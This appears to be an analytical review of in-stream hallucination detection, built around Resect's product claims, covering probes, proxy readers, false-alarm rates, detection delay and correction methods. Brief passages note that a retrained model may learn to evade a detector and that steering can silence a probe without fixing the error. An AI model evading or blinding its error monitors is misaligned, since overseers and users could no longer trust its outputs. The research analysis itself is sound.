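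Training a probe can cost much more than running one. Some prompts in Google's tests had nearly a million tokens, and the activations for a full set of them didn't fit in its AI chips' memory. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so Kramár and colleagues looked for probe designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

These results are encouraging for Resect mainly on price. Google's probes check the user's text for dangerous topics, which is a different problem from finding a wrong year in the model's output. Kramár and colleagues did not study flagging an answer while the model is still writing it.

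### Closed models

Google could install these probes because it runs Gemini. A bank that uses Gemini through Google's service receives the model's text but not its activations, so it could not install them. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists full access to internal states for open-weight models and only the final text for closed ones. Some services have also returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which give some indication of a model's uncertainty but can't replace activations.

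The need for access to a model's activations is the biggest practical limit on a product like Resect's. GPT-6.2 Astra, which guessed often in Artificial Analysis's test, is a closed model, so the customers who might most want an in-stream detector can't attach one.

One solution is for the model's maker to run the tool and pass the warnings on to customers. Google's example shows that this is technically straightforward, but it also suggests that a large developer would build its own tool. Resect would have to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic that its detector is better than anything their own researchers can make. Customers would also have to trust the maker to record its own model's mistakes honestly.

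Customers could instead switch to an open-weight model. Qwen3-8B's parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on a single GPU. Larger models need several, but this doesn't seem to seriously hinder observing them. Yu and colleagues split the layers of a 14-billion-parameter model across up to four GPUs, each recording its own share, and the overhead stayed between 1.7% and 3.3%.

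Even when a model's parameters are downloadable, a company that rents the model from a hosting service usually still gets only text, unless the host agrees to install the hooks. Switching to an open-weight model can also mean accepting a weaker one. The fair comparison for a buyer is between an open-weight model with Resect's tools and the best closed model without them. If the closed model makes fewer errors to begin with, the tools may not correct enough of the open-weight model's errors to match it.

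### Reading the text with a second model

A third approach doesn't require access to the closed model's activations. The customer gives the closed model's finished text to a smaller open-weight model and examines the smaller model's activations as it processes the text.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested this in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* with seven readers of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The reader processes a source document, a question and an answer in a single pass and generates no text. Hooks collect most of the system's 18 kinds of signal. One that doesn't come from activations is the score from Vectara's hallucination detector. A group of classifiers, trained on up to 72,135 labeled examples, turns the signals into a verdict. The most useful signal measures how strongly each part of the reader's attention step connects the answer to the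 source document, on the theory that this connection weakens when the answer strays from the source. In one of the classifiers, that signal and a measure of how widely the attention is spread made up over 88% of the total importance.

On RAGTruth, the seven readers had AUCs between 0.814 and 0.837. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Reader size made little difference, and the smallest reader got 0.825. The best F1 score, which balances the share of warnings that are correct against the share of hallucinations caught, was 0.717.

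These figures are probably a little too high. Singh and colleagues took their training and test examples from the same pool of 15,090 answers, and RAGTruth contains answers by six models to the same questions, so the classifiers had probably seen many of the test documents in training. The paper's reported AUC of 0.849 on GPT-4 text would be the most relevant figure for closed models, but it doesn't measure how well the method works on GPT-4. According to the limitations section, the data had no labels for which model wrote each answer, and the groups were "synthetic".

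The readers did worse on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark Resect used for Veritas, which Singh and colleagues had kept out of training. Their balanced accuracy was between 67.1% and 69.9%, compared with 75.0% for the original MiniCheck. Singh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to document length, since they cut training documents off at 1,200 characters and the benchmark's documents average about 3,000. On the longer documents, between six and nine of the signals reversed direction, so values that had indicated a hallucination now indicated a sound answer. Singh and colleagues expect retraining to close most of the gap, but have not yet shown this.

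*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) provides better evidence. It uses a much simpler design, with one linear probe on the average of a middle layer's activations over the answer. On RAGTruth's official test set of 2,700 answers, four reader models of 3 to 14 billion parameters scored between 0.879 and 0.894. The reader took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on a data-center GPU, and the probe took less than half a millisecond. Excluding one of the six answer-writing models from training lowered the score by only about 0.02, so the method should work reasonably well on answers from a closed model it hasn't seen.

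When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four readers directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported, AUC was only 0.418 to 0.728. This comparison favors the probe, which had learned from 15,090 labeled answers, while the readers had no such training. LettuceDetect, a text-based detector that was trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.864, so the advantage of using activations is closer to two or three hundredths. Averaging the two methods' scores raised AUC to 0.924, which suggests that each catches errors the other misses.

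The probe's F1 score at the standard threshold dropped to about 0.40 on text from the two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of answers. Today's best models may well hallucinate at a similar rate when they work from a supplied document.

A second model can do this only after the text exists, so it is a post-hoc check even though it uses activations. Those activations reflect how the second model processes the answer, not how uncertain the first model was when writing it. Both studies supplied a source document for comparison. Without one, a small reader model has the same problem as Veritas. The review of the field suggests measuring how improbable the text is to the reader model, but a model with no information about the composer would assign about the same probability to the correct year as to the wrong one.

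### The routes open to Resect

GeekWire describes the product as in-stream, which doesn't fit a second reader but does fit the other two routes. Of those, an open-weight model run by the customer seems more likely, because the outside models that Resect says it has worked with are all open-weight, and the launch coverage mentions no agreement with the maker of a closed model.

Resect hasn't said what it would offer a hospital or publisher that already depends on a closed model and doesn't want to switch. It could sell Veritas as an ordinary fact-checker, or put a probe on Veritas's activations while Veritas processes the closed model's answers. Rathmayr and colleagues' results make the second option worth trying, and Resect already has the model it would need. Neither option would let Resect change what the closed model does while it generates an answer.

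## Detecting a hallucination while it is being written

On an open-weight model, Resect could read every activation with little extra computation, but it would still have to use them to identify false statements. The usual tool is a probe trained on examples of true and false statements. Resect hasn't said whether it uses probes, but they fit its description of the product well, and researchers have been testing them on hallucinations since at least 2023.

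That year Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They gave a language model true and false statements and trained a small neural network, SAPLMA, to use the model's activations to tell which statements were true. Researchers still compare new detectors with SAPLMA. Much of the later work uses linear probes, which are simpler.

### How to train a probe

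A developer has the model answer thousands of questions and saves the answers. People, or another AI model with web search, then mark the false parts. If an answer says that a little-known composer died in 1891 but she died in 1888, the tokens of "1891" get the label 1 and the correct tokens around them get the label 0.

The developer then runs the answers through the model again and records each token's activations at one layer. The probe converts each list of activations, *h*, into a probability that the token belongs to a false statement:

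*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

The part in brackets is shorthand for the linear probe's weighted sum. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), turns any number *z* into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12.

At first the weights are arbitrary, so the probabilities are useless. Training software adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a penalty, which is −log *p* for a token with the label 1 and −log(1 − *p*) for a token with the label 0. The penalty for giving the false date a probability of 0.9 is 0.1, while the penalty for giving it 0.1 is 2.3.

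Finally, the developer chooses a threshold above which the software flags a statement. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of false statements flagged, but also raises the false positive rate, the share of correct statements flagged. AUC, the measure used in the proxy-reader studies, summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a customer can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect at a particular threshold.

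Detecting hallucinations takes only simple mathematics, and more complicated methods seem to add little. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied three models with about 7 billion parameters on three datasets. On average, activations from hallucinated and sound examples differed along one direction, and detection fell to chance when they removed that direction. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.952 and matched or beat 12 more complex designs. Their examples came in matched pairs, which removes much of the variation present in a real product, so 0.952 is probably close to the best case.

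### Invented names and dates in long answers

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents the published system most like the one Resect describes. The system scores every token while the model writes a long answer, looking for invented entities, which are names, dates, citations and similar details. An entity has a clear beginning and end, whereas a claim can stretch over a whole sentence, so software that checks claims has to wait for the sentence to finish.

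Obeso and colleagues collected answers to LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual prompts, and to a new set ten times as large that covers specialist topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which gave the model many chances to invent them. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers, and they labeled an entity as hallucinated unless Claude found support for it.

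Claude made a fair number of mistakes. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with it on 84% of them. In another test, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of them (81%) but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

In a false phrase such as "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, so a training penalty on every token would punish the probe for giving "born in" a low score. The penalty therefore shifted toward the highest score within each entity as training went on. This let the probe flag a false entity with a single high score, while still requiring low scores throughout a correct one.

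Obeso and colleagues tested two kinds of probe. The linear probe leaves the language model unchanged. The other uses LoRA, a technique that adds small trainable parts to the model's layers. These make the model's errors easier to detect but can also change what it writes. A penalty on such changes kept them small. On Llama-3.1-8B, a LoRA probe with this penalty still had an AUC of 0.89, and GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, slightly preferred the altered model's answers to the original's.

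The table shows their results for Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the recall at a 10% false positive rate. Semantic entropy is an older method that samples several answers to the same question from a model and measures how much they differ in meaning.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 / 39% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.90 / 72% |
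| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 / 26% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.91 / 71% |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.81 / 55% | 0.95 / 86% | 0.98 / 95% |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.79 / 40% | 0.86 / 69% | 0.88 / 65% |

The probes do much better than semantic entropy on long answers, where Resect's customers in publishing and research would need them to. On short answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe has no advantage over a simple measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token, which had an AUC of 0.94 compared with the probe's 0.92.

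The excellent trivia scores are also a poor guide to performance on long documents. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and training on more short answers didn't close the gap. Short answers are much cheaper to label, so a startup would be tempted to train on them.

On long factual answers, the best probe misses more than a quarter of the invented entities while wrongly flagging one in ten correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use. They also point out that many errors connect real things in the wrong way. If a model credits a real discovery to a real scientist who didn't make it, for example, the answer contains no invented name for the probe to detect.

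### Wrong tool calls

AI agents often complete a task by calling a tool, which means writing a structured request for another program to carry out. A request to a loan calculator, for example, contains the amount, the interest rate and the number of years. If the model fills in the wrong rate, the calculator returns the wrong payment with no sign of the error.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, tried to catch such mistakes. The Amazon team took conversations from a public dataset, removed the correct tool call and had a model write its own. They labeled the new call hallucinated if its tool or values differed from those in the original. The tasks covered arithmetic, personal finance, health, sustainability and shopping. Their probe is a small neural network that reads the model's last layer after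 the model finishes writing the call but before any program runs it.

The table gives results by model. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows the accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm.

| Model | Wrong calls caught | Correct calls flagged | Alarms that are right | Accuracy | Accuracy with no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 3% | 86% | 86% | 76% |
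| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 18% | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen 7B | 62% | 24% | 34% | 74% | 83% |

The GPT-OSS result could be useful, since six in seven alarms are right. The Qwen result is poor, because two in three alarms are wrong and overall accuracy is lower than it would be from doing nothing.

Healy and colleagues compared the probe with two methods that run the agent three times and check whether its calls agree. Both methods were 94% to 95% accurate on all three models and raised almost no false alarms. Healy and colleagues credit the probe with higher recall than both, but the recall figures in that comparison average correct and wrong calls together. The probe caught fewer wrong calls than the repeated runs on GPT-OSS (53% against 79%) and Llama (61% against 73%), and more on Qwen (62% against 45%).

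Even these scores may be too high. The team set aside only a fifth of the dataset's 2,411 calls for testing, but the counts for GPT-OSS and Llama add up to all 2,411, so the results may include calls used to train the probe. The probe's main advantage is that it lowers computing costs by needing one run instead of three. A bank more concerned about a wrong transfer than about those costs would probably choose the three runs.

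### New subjects and new models

A probe can score well by recognizing the topic of an answer instead of whether it is false. If the false answers in its training data are mostly about medieval history, it can learn to recognize medieval history. Rathmayr and colleagues measured a mild form of this in their probes on smaller reader models. Models hallucinate more on some of RAGTruth's tasks than on others, so recognizing the task raises a probe's score. Their best probe had an AUC of 0.894 on all tasks together but averaged 0.859 when they scored each task separately.

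The effect can be much worse. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) compares linear probes with several more complex detectors, including SAPLMA. All of them performed close to random guessing on datasets they weren't trained on, even when the questions and answers were similar to those in the training data. *ICR Probe* (2025) tests a detector that tracks how activations change from layer to layer. Its AUC was at least 0.66 on every unfamiliar dataset, which is better than SAPLMA's but still weak.

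*PARALLAX* (2026), a re-test of published detectors, reports mixed results. Five methods that read internal states performed near chance on every dataset. SAPLMA and a newer method called DRIFT did better, with average AUCs of about 0.88 across 12 models on the HaluBench benchmark. DRIFT's AUC was only 0.73 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Obeso and colleagues' probes performed no worse on the medical questions in HealthBench, which they had not seen in training. This is probably because their training data was broad, with about 25,000 answers from five models on many subjects. HealthBench also asks for long factual answers, so it differs less from the training data than it might seem. The result on mathematics is more surprising, because the solutions contain no invented names or dates. Solution length could explain part of it, though. Each solution's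 score is the highest score of any token in it, and hard problems tend to have long solutions with more chances for a high score.

This makes the choice of training data at least as important for Resect as the design of the detector. Rathmayr and colleagues do not claim that their probes work in medicine, law or finance, or in any language but English. Resect would have to test its detector on medical and financial documents before selling it in those fields.

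Moving to a new model is easier. The old probe won't work, because its weights apply to particular positions in one model's activations and another model arranges its activations differently. The developer has to train a new probe but can reuse the labeled text. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUC was within 0.02 of the AUC of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. Rathmayr and colleagues needed less than an hour on one GPU to record the activations for each new model.

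According to Ynetnews' *Can AI catch itself lying?*, a group at the Technion in Israel built a detector called ACT-ViT that treats the activations from all layers and tokens as a kind of image. It converts each model's activations into a shared format, so a new model needs only a small extra component. The article reports that performance stayed strong on a model new to the detector, but gives no scores. Such a design would save a lot of work for a company that wants to support DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, and every new version of each.

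### Errors that look like knowledge

Probes may be almost unable to detect some hallucinations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, and that a model can do so and still be wrong.

Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use that strong association to complete a sentence about where he studied, correctly by their account. It can also use it to write that he was born in Chicago, which is false. If someone asks where an obscure person was born, the model has no such association and produces a city more or less at random.

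To test the idea, Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 fill-in-the-blank facts to two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They stopped each model from passing information from the subject's name to the place where it predicts the answer, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. A large change means the answer depended on the name. They called an error "associated" if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

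They trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUCs.

| What the detector uses | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
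| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Probes are good at finding errors that come from missing knowledge. They are only somewhat better than guessing at finding associated errors, and the model's own confidence does not help find those.

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors, but they were more common on subjects people are likely to ask about. Their share rose from about 1% of errors on the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers to nearly 30% on the most popular ones. A probe would therefore be less useful to a publisher that mostly writes about famous people than you would expect from the overall scores.

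One objection is that Cheang and colleagues partly built this result into their categories. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than a typical correct answer does, so the group is bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. They acknowledge this and point to measurements they did not use for the sorting. For example, activations at the name were about as strong for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to 5% weaker for unassociated errors. The similarity seems real, though the sorting may exaggerate it.

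There seems to be no direct published rebuttal. *D-Score* (2026), a paper about another internal signal, more or less accepts the limit. It defines its target errors as unsupported claims to which the model assigns little belief, which excludes false claims that the model treats as true.

Obeso and colleagues' trivia result is the best evidence that a probe can catch associated errors, although they didn't present it as a reply to Cheang and colleagues. Trivia questions are often about well-known people and places, where associated errors should be common, yet their LoRA probe caught 95% of wrong answers at a 10% false positive rate. LoRA training may bring out information that a simple probe can't reach. Or most of the wrong answers may have come from missing knowledge, since the paper does not separate the two kinds of error. Cheang and colleagues used small models, one-fact sentences and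 2,000 training examples per probe, so a larger-scale attempt might do better. Until someone tests a stronger probe on associated errors alone, it is safest to assume that a detector like Resect's would miss many of them.

### False alarms when errors are rare

As with Veritas, false alarms can outnumber the errors that a detector catches, and the problem grows as errors become rarer. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 20 of them are false. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches 16 of the 20, but it also flags 98 of the 980 correct claims, so 16 of its 114 alarms (14%) are right. An editor would have to check about seven flagged passages to find one error.

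In general, if a share *π* of claims is false, the recall is *r* and the false positive rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are right is

*rπ* / [*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)]

When *π* is small, the second term in the brackets dominates unless *f* is small too. Cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% reduces the false alarms from 98 to about 10, and 62% of the alarms are then correct.

That calculation keeps recall at 80%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold also misses more errors. Obeso and colleagues don't report recall at a 1% false positive rate, but one can estimate it by assuming that the probe's scores for true and false entities follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.905, this gives 72% recall at a 10% false positive rate, which matches their measurement, and about 32% at a 1% false positive rate.

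| Detector | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 80% recall, 10% false positives | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Example: 80% recall, 1% false positives | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| LoRA probe: 72% recall, 10% false positives | 14 | 98 | 13% |
| LoRA probe, estimated: 32% recall, 1% false positives | 6 | 10 | 39% |

So a customer using today's best probe would have to choose between getting many false alarms and missing two-thirds of the errors. The choice is easier with a language model that makes more errors. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were false, the detector in the first row would catch 160 of them and raise 80 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. Detectors of this kind therefore become less useful as language models improve, which is a drawback for a company that sells them.

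When errors are rare, "hallucinated" labels in the training data are also less reliable. If a fifth of the entities in Obeso and colleagues' answers were false, Claude's error rates imply that it would correctly mark 161 out of 1,000 entities as hallucinated and wrongly mark another 126. About 44% of the "hallucinated" labels would then be wrong. The probe may be better than its scores suggest, since it loses points whenever it correctly leaves a mislabeled entity unflagged. But it may also have learned some of Claude's mistakes, which would raise its scores because Claude labeled the test answers too.

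### How long an alarm takes

An in-stream detector checks every token, and each check can raise a false alarm. The detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but the model keeps writing while it waits. Statisticians have studied this trade-off for decades in settings such as factory quality control. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* traces to E. S. Page in 1954.

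CUSUM keeps a running score:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + log[*p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)])

Here *x* stands for the measurements at token *t*, *p*₁(*x*) for how likely they are if the model is hallucinating, and *p*₀(*x*) for how likely they are if it isn't. Measurements that are 4.5 times as likely under hallucination add log 4.5, or about 1.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the score. Measurements that are more likely without hallucination reduce the score, but never below zero. Without that floor, a long accurate passage would push the score so far down that the detector would be slow to react to a later error. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

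For one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, the threshold needs to be about log 10,000, or 9.2. If each hallucinated token adds 1.5 nats on average, the score reaches the threshold after about six tokens. Many names and dates are shorter than that, so the model would finish writing "1891" before the alarm. Allowing 100 times as many false alarms, or one per 100 tokens, lowers the threshold to 4.6 but only halves the delay, to about three tokens.

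In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied this theory to RAGTruth's word-level labels. About 4% of the tokens in the test answers are hallucinated. Once a hallucination starts, it has a 91% chance of continuing at each further token, so hallucinations last about 11 tokens on average.

A 1971 theorem by Gary Lorden sets a lower limit on the average detection delay. When false alarms are rare, this limit is roughly log *γ* / *D*, where *γ* is the average number of tokens between false alarms and *D* is the average evidence per hallucinated token. Itkin estimated *D* at 3.5 nats for the measurements in the study. For any detector using those measurements, the limit is therefore about 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens and 2.6 tokens at one per 10,000.

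Real detectors were much slower. These are the results at one false alarm per 100 tokens:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the hallucination | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent neural network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Theoretical limit | 1.3 tokens | n/a |

The fastest detector took about as long to flag a hallucination as the average hallucination lasts, and it missed three out of four hallucinations. If each miss counts as the longest possible delay, every detector's average delay was between 56 and 66 tokens, in a dataset where an answer has about 126 tokens.

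At that answer length, one false alarm per 100 tokens is also more than one per answer, which no customer would accept. Itkin calculates that limiting false alarms to 1% of sound answers would take a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens, but didn't test any detector at that rate. The neural network extracted only about 0.78 nats per token from the measurements, so theory would give a delay of about 12 tokens at a threshold of 9.2. The network's measured delay at the looser setting was already twice the theoretical one.

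These detectors used text statistics, the model's output probabilities and scores for whether the source supports the text, but not activations. Itkin concludes that better measurements would shorten the delay more than a more elaborate detector would, which is an argument for Resect's approach. Activations could well provide more evidence per token, but neither Resect nor Obeso and colleagues have published delays for comparison.

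More evidence per token would help less if most of it comes from a single token. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) examined output probabilities for four models on RAGTruth. These probabilities detected the first token of a hallucination fairly well, with an AUC near 0.8, but were barely better than chance on later tokens. This fits the composer example, where the model is unsure of the year but not of the words that follow it. CUSUM works best when evidence keeps coming in, so a detector that misses the first token may gain little by waiting. Snel and Oh suspect that activations would carry a stronger signal, but did not test this.

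Waiting may help more in long chains of reasoning, where one mistake affects many later steps. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues treat hallucination as a condition that develops over the whole chain, and combine judgments of individual steps into a running signal.

### Acting "before a hallucination can occur"

Whether Resect can act before a hallucination occurs, as GeekWire reports, depends on when its software steps in.

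Resect's detector could act before the model writes anything. Cheang and colleagues' probe at the subject's name uses only the question, and on LLaMA it separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.91. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also tests whether hallucinations can be predicted before generation. For a short question about an obscure person, Resect's claim could therefore be literally true much of the time. In a long report, the model adds names and dates that aren't in the question, and a check at the start can't cover those.

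It could also act at each token, as Obeso and colleagues' probe does. But that probe scores a token from activations that the model computes after choosing it, so "1891" is already part of the answer when the score arrives. The probe is also 95% of the way through the model's layers, which leaves few layers in which to change the next token during the same pass. The software would have to go back and remove the date. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes back to the faulty token and regenerates the text from there.

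The easiest option is to show the text to the reader slightly late. At 7 milliseconds per token, holding back the latest 12 tokens delays the answer by less than a tenth of a second. The reader would never see a hallucination that the detector caught within those 12 tokens. If "before" only has to mean before the reader sees the error, detection delay is a minor problem for Resect compared with errors that never trigger an alarm.

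Resect's claim is plausible for some hallucinations, mainly those in which the model lacks the fact and the software can hold back or rewrite a few words. No published detector comes close to supporting the claim for hallucinations in general. Walton's claim of exact detection goes even further beyond the published evidence. The best published probe for long answers misses more than a quarter of invented details, even at a generous false-alarm rate.

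## Changing what the model says

Flagging a possible error doesn't improve an answer unless the software acts on the flag. Resect told SiliconANGLE that its technology "surgically fixes" failures, but it hasn't named a method. Researchers have tried six main methods, and the table starts with the one that interferes least with the model.

| Method | What the software needs | What the reader gets | Main weakness |
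|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | An alarm | "I don't know", or a gap | False alarms delete correct statements |
| Retry | An alarm and the text so far | A different statement | The new statement may be false too |
| Retrieve and rewrite | An alarm and something to search | A statement with a source | Slow, and useless without a good source |
| Steer | A direction in the activations and a strength | Different wording, often more cautious | Adds no facts and has side effects |
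| Suppress | A list of neurons or features | An answer without their influence | They also do other jobs |
| Retrain | A detector, many prompts and training hardware | A changed model | The model may learn to evade the detector |

### Abstaining, retrying and searching

In the composer example, suppose that the right year is 1888, but the model writes "1891" and the detector flags it.

The software could stop the model and write "I don't know when she died". This removes the false date but leaves the reader without an answer. False alarms would also remove correct claims. If only 2% of claims were false, deleting everything flagged by the best published probe for long answers would remove about seven correct claims for every false one.

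The software could also show the model a flagged claim and ask it whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Features as Rewards*, using their probe to flag claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. Without extra training, Gemma properly retracted only 13% of the false claims the probe caught and corrected another 4%.

To retry, the software deletes "1891", goes back to "She died in" and draws another year. Each draw has only a 10% chance of producing 1888. If the detector flags 80% of wrong years and 10% of right ones, each draw has an 18% chance of producing a wrong year that passes and a 9% chance of producing the right year and having it pass. Software that retried until a year passed would therefore show a wrong year two times in three, while software that abstained at the first flag would show one only 18% of the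 time.

This assumes that the detector judges each draw independently, which is pessimistic because a good detector might flag every year when the model hasn't learned the date. Retrying also works much better when the model has learned the fact but drew an unlikely token. If the model gave 1888 a probability of 80%, the year that passed the detector would be right about 95% of the time.

A more careful version produces many attempts and picks the best. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma respond to each flagged claim 32 times and used another pair of probes to choose among the responses. Proper retractions rose from 13% to 19% and corrections from 4% to 11%. With eight times as many attempts (256), the figures were only slightly higher, at 20% and 14%. When Gemma graded the 256 attempts in writing, the figures were only 16% and 6%, so choosing by its activations worked better than choosing by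 its written grades.

Retrieval is the most direct way to bring in a fact the model lacks. The software searches for the composer, gives the model a biography that contains the date 1888, and has it rewrite the sentence. This fails if no biography exists, if the search finds another person with the same name, or if the biography is wrong.

Web search is fairly reliable for checking citations. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) compared references written by language models with a database of publications, and had a model with web search settle the doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 verdicts. This figure measures the accuracy of checking, not rewriting, and a reference is easier to look up than most facts.

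Checking every claim with a web search is expensive. Prasad and colleagues' estimates put the cost of having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grade Gemma's responses with web search at 3.5 cents per response. At that price, checking all 60 or so claims in one of Gemma's long answers would cost about two dollars, while checking only the six that their probe typically flagged would cost 21 cents. A detector like Resect's could therefore be worth buying just to decide when to search, although the errors it missed would stay in the answer. Resect could also use Veritas to compare the rewritten sentence with the source, but it hasn't described such a product.

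### Steering the activations

Steering changes the activations at a chosen layer while the model is running:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the layer's list of numbers for a token, *v* is a list of the same size that represents a direction, and *α* is a single number that sets the strength. To find *v*, a developer can run the model on many sound answers and many hallucinated ones, average the activations for each group, and subtract the hallucinated average from the sound one. The developer usually scales *v* to a length of 1. A probe's weights can also serve as *v*.

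A positive *α* moves the activations toward those of sound answers, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. If *α* is too small, the text hardly changes. If it is too large, the activations become unlike any the model produced in training, and the text may stop making sense. No formula gives the right value, so developers try several.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with simpler ways of controlling a model. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two small Gemma models, and tested how well each method could make a model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method couldn't score well by repeating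 the concept in irrelevant or incoherent text.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Of the methods that act on activations, only one was competitive, and Wu and colleagues had designed it themselves. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*, where steering with features came close to fine-tuning with LoRA when they used labeled examples to choose the features. Neither study tested whether steering makes a model more accurate, but given the ranking, Resect's customers could easily tell the same model to say when it is unsure and see how much Resect's tools add.

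The results on hallucination itself are poor. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports steering seven models, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, along the direction that a probe used to detect hallucinations. Each model was tested at six strengths, three positive and three negative. None of the 42 combinations turned any hallucinated answers into correct ones. The paper suggests that the direction may accompany hallucinations without causing them, or that steering one layer at one position with a fixed strength was too crude. Models this small probably also lacked many of the facts.

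A missing fact is a basic problem for steering, because *v* is normally the same for every question. Suppose the software steers at the last layer, where the model turns its activations into token scores. Apart from a rescaling step, each score is a weighted sum of the activations, so adding *αv* changes the score for "1888" by a fixed amount, no matter who the question is about. A vector that lifted 1888 above 1891 for this composer would also do so for a composer who died in 1891.

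Steering at an earlier layer is more flexible because the remaining layers process the altered activations, so the effect can depend on the question. It might help a model recall a date it has stored but rarely uses. But if the date is in neither the model's parameters nor the prompt, a general-purpose *v* can't supply it. Blocking a false answer is easier because the same caution is useful for every unknown date. For the composer, successful steering would most likely produce "I'm not certain when she died", which is much the same result as abstention.

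Steering can also stop the detector from flagging an error without correcting it. If *v* is the probe's own direction reversed, steering will lower the probe's score. The probe's estimate of the probability that a token is false could drop from 88% to 12% while the model still writes 1891. The absence of a flag after steering is therefore not evidence that the software fixed the error.

Steering does better when the model has the correct information but gives a different answer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a 60% cut in dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark, in which the instructions push a model to be dishonest. Other researchers had earlier achieved a 15% cut. The new methods also largely preserved the model's abilities. Most invented dates aren't lies, though, so these results are only weak evidence about whether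 steering would fix them.

Changing one behavior often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the rest in three open-weight models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering toward one behavior could strengthen a second, even though steering toward the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so a developer can't rule them out by checking that two directions differ. The paper also offers a method for predicting side effects before deployment, which would be useful to a company selling to banks and hospitals.

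### Suppressing neurons and features

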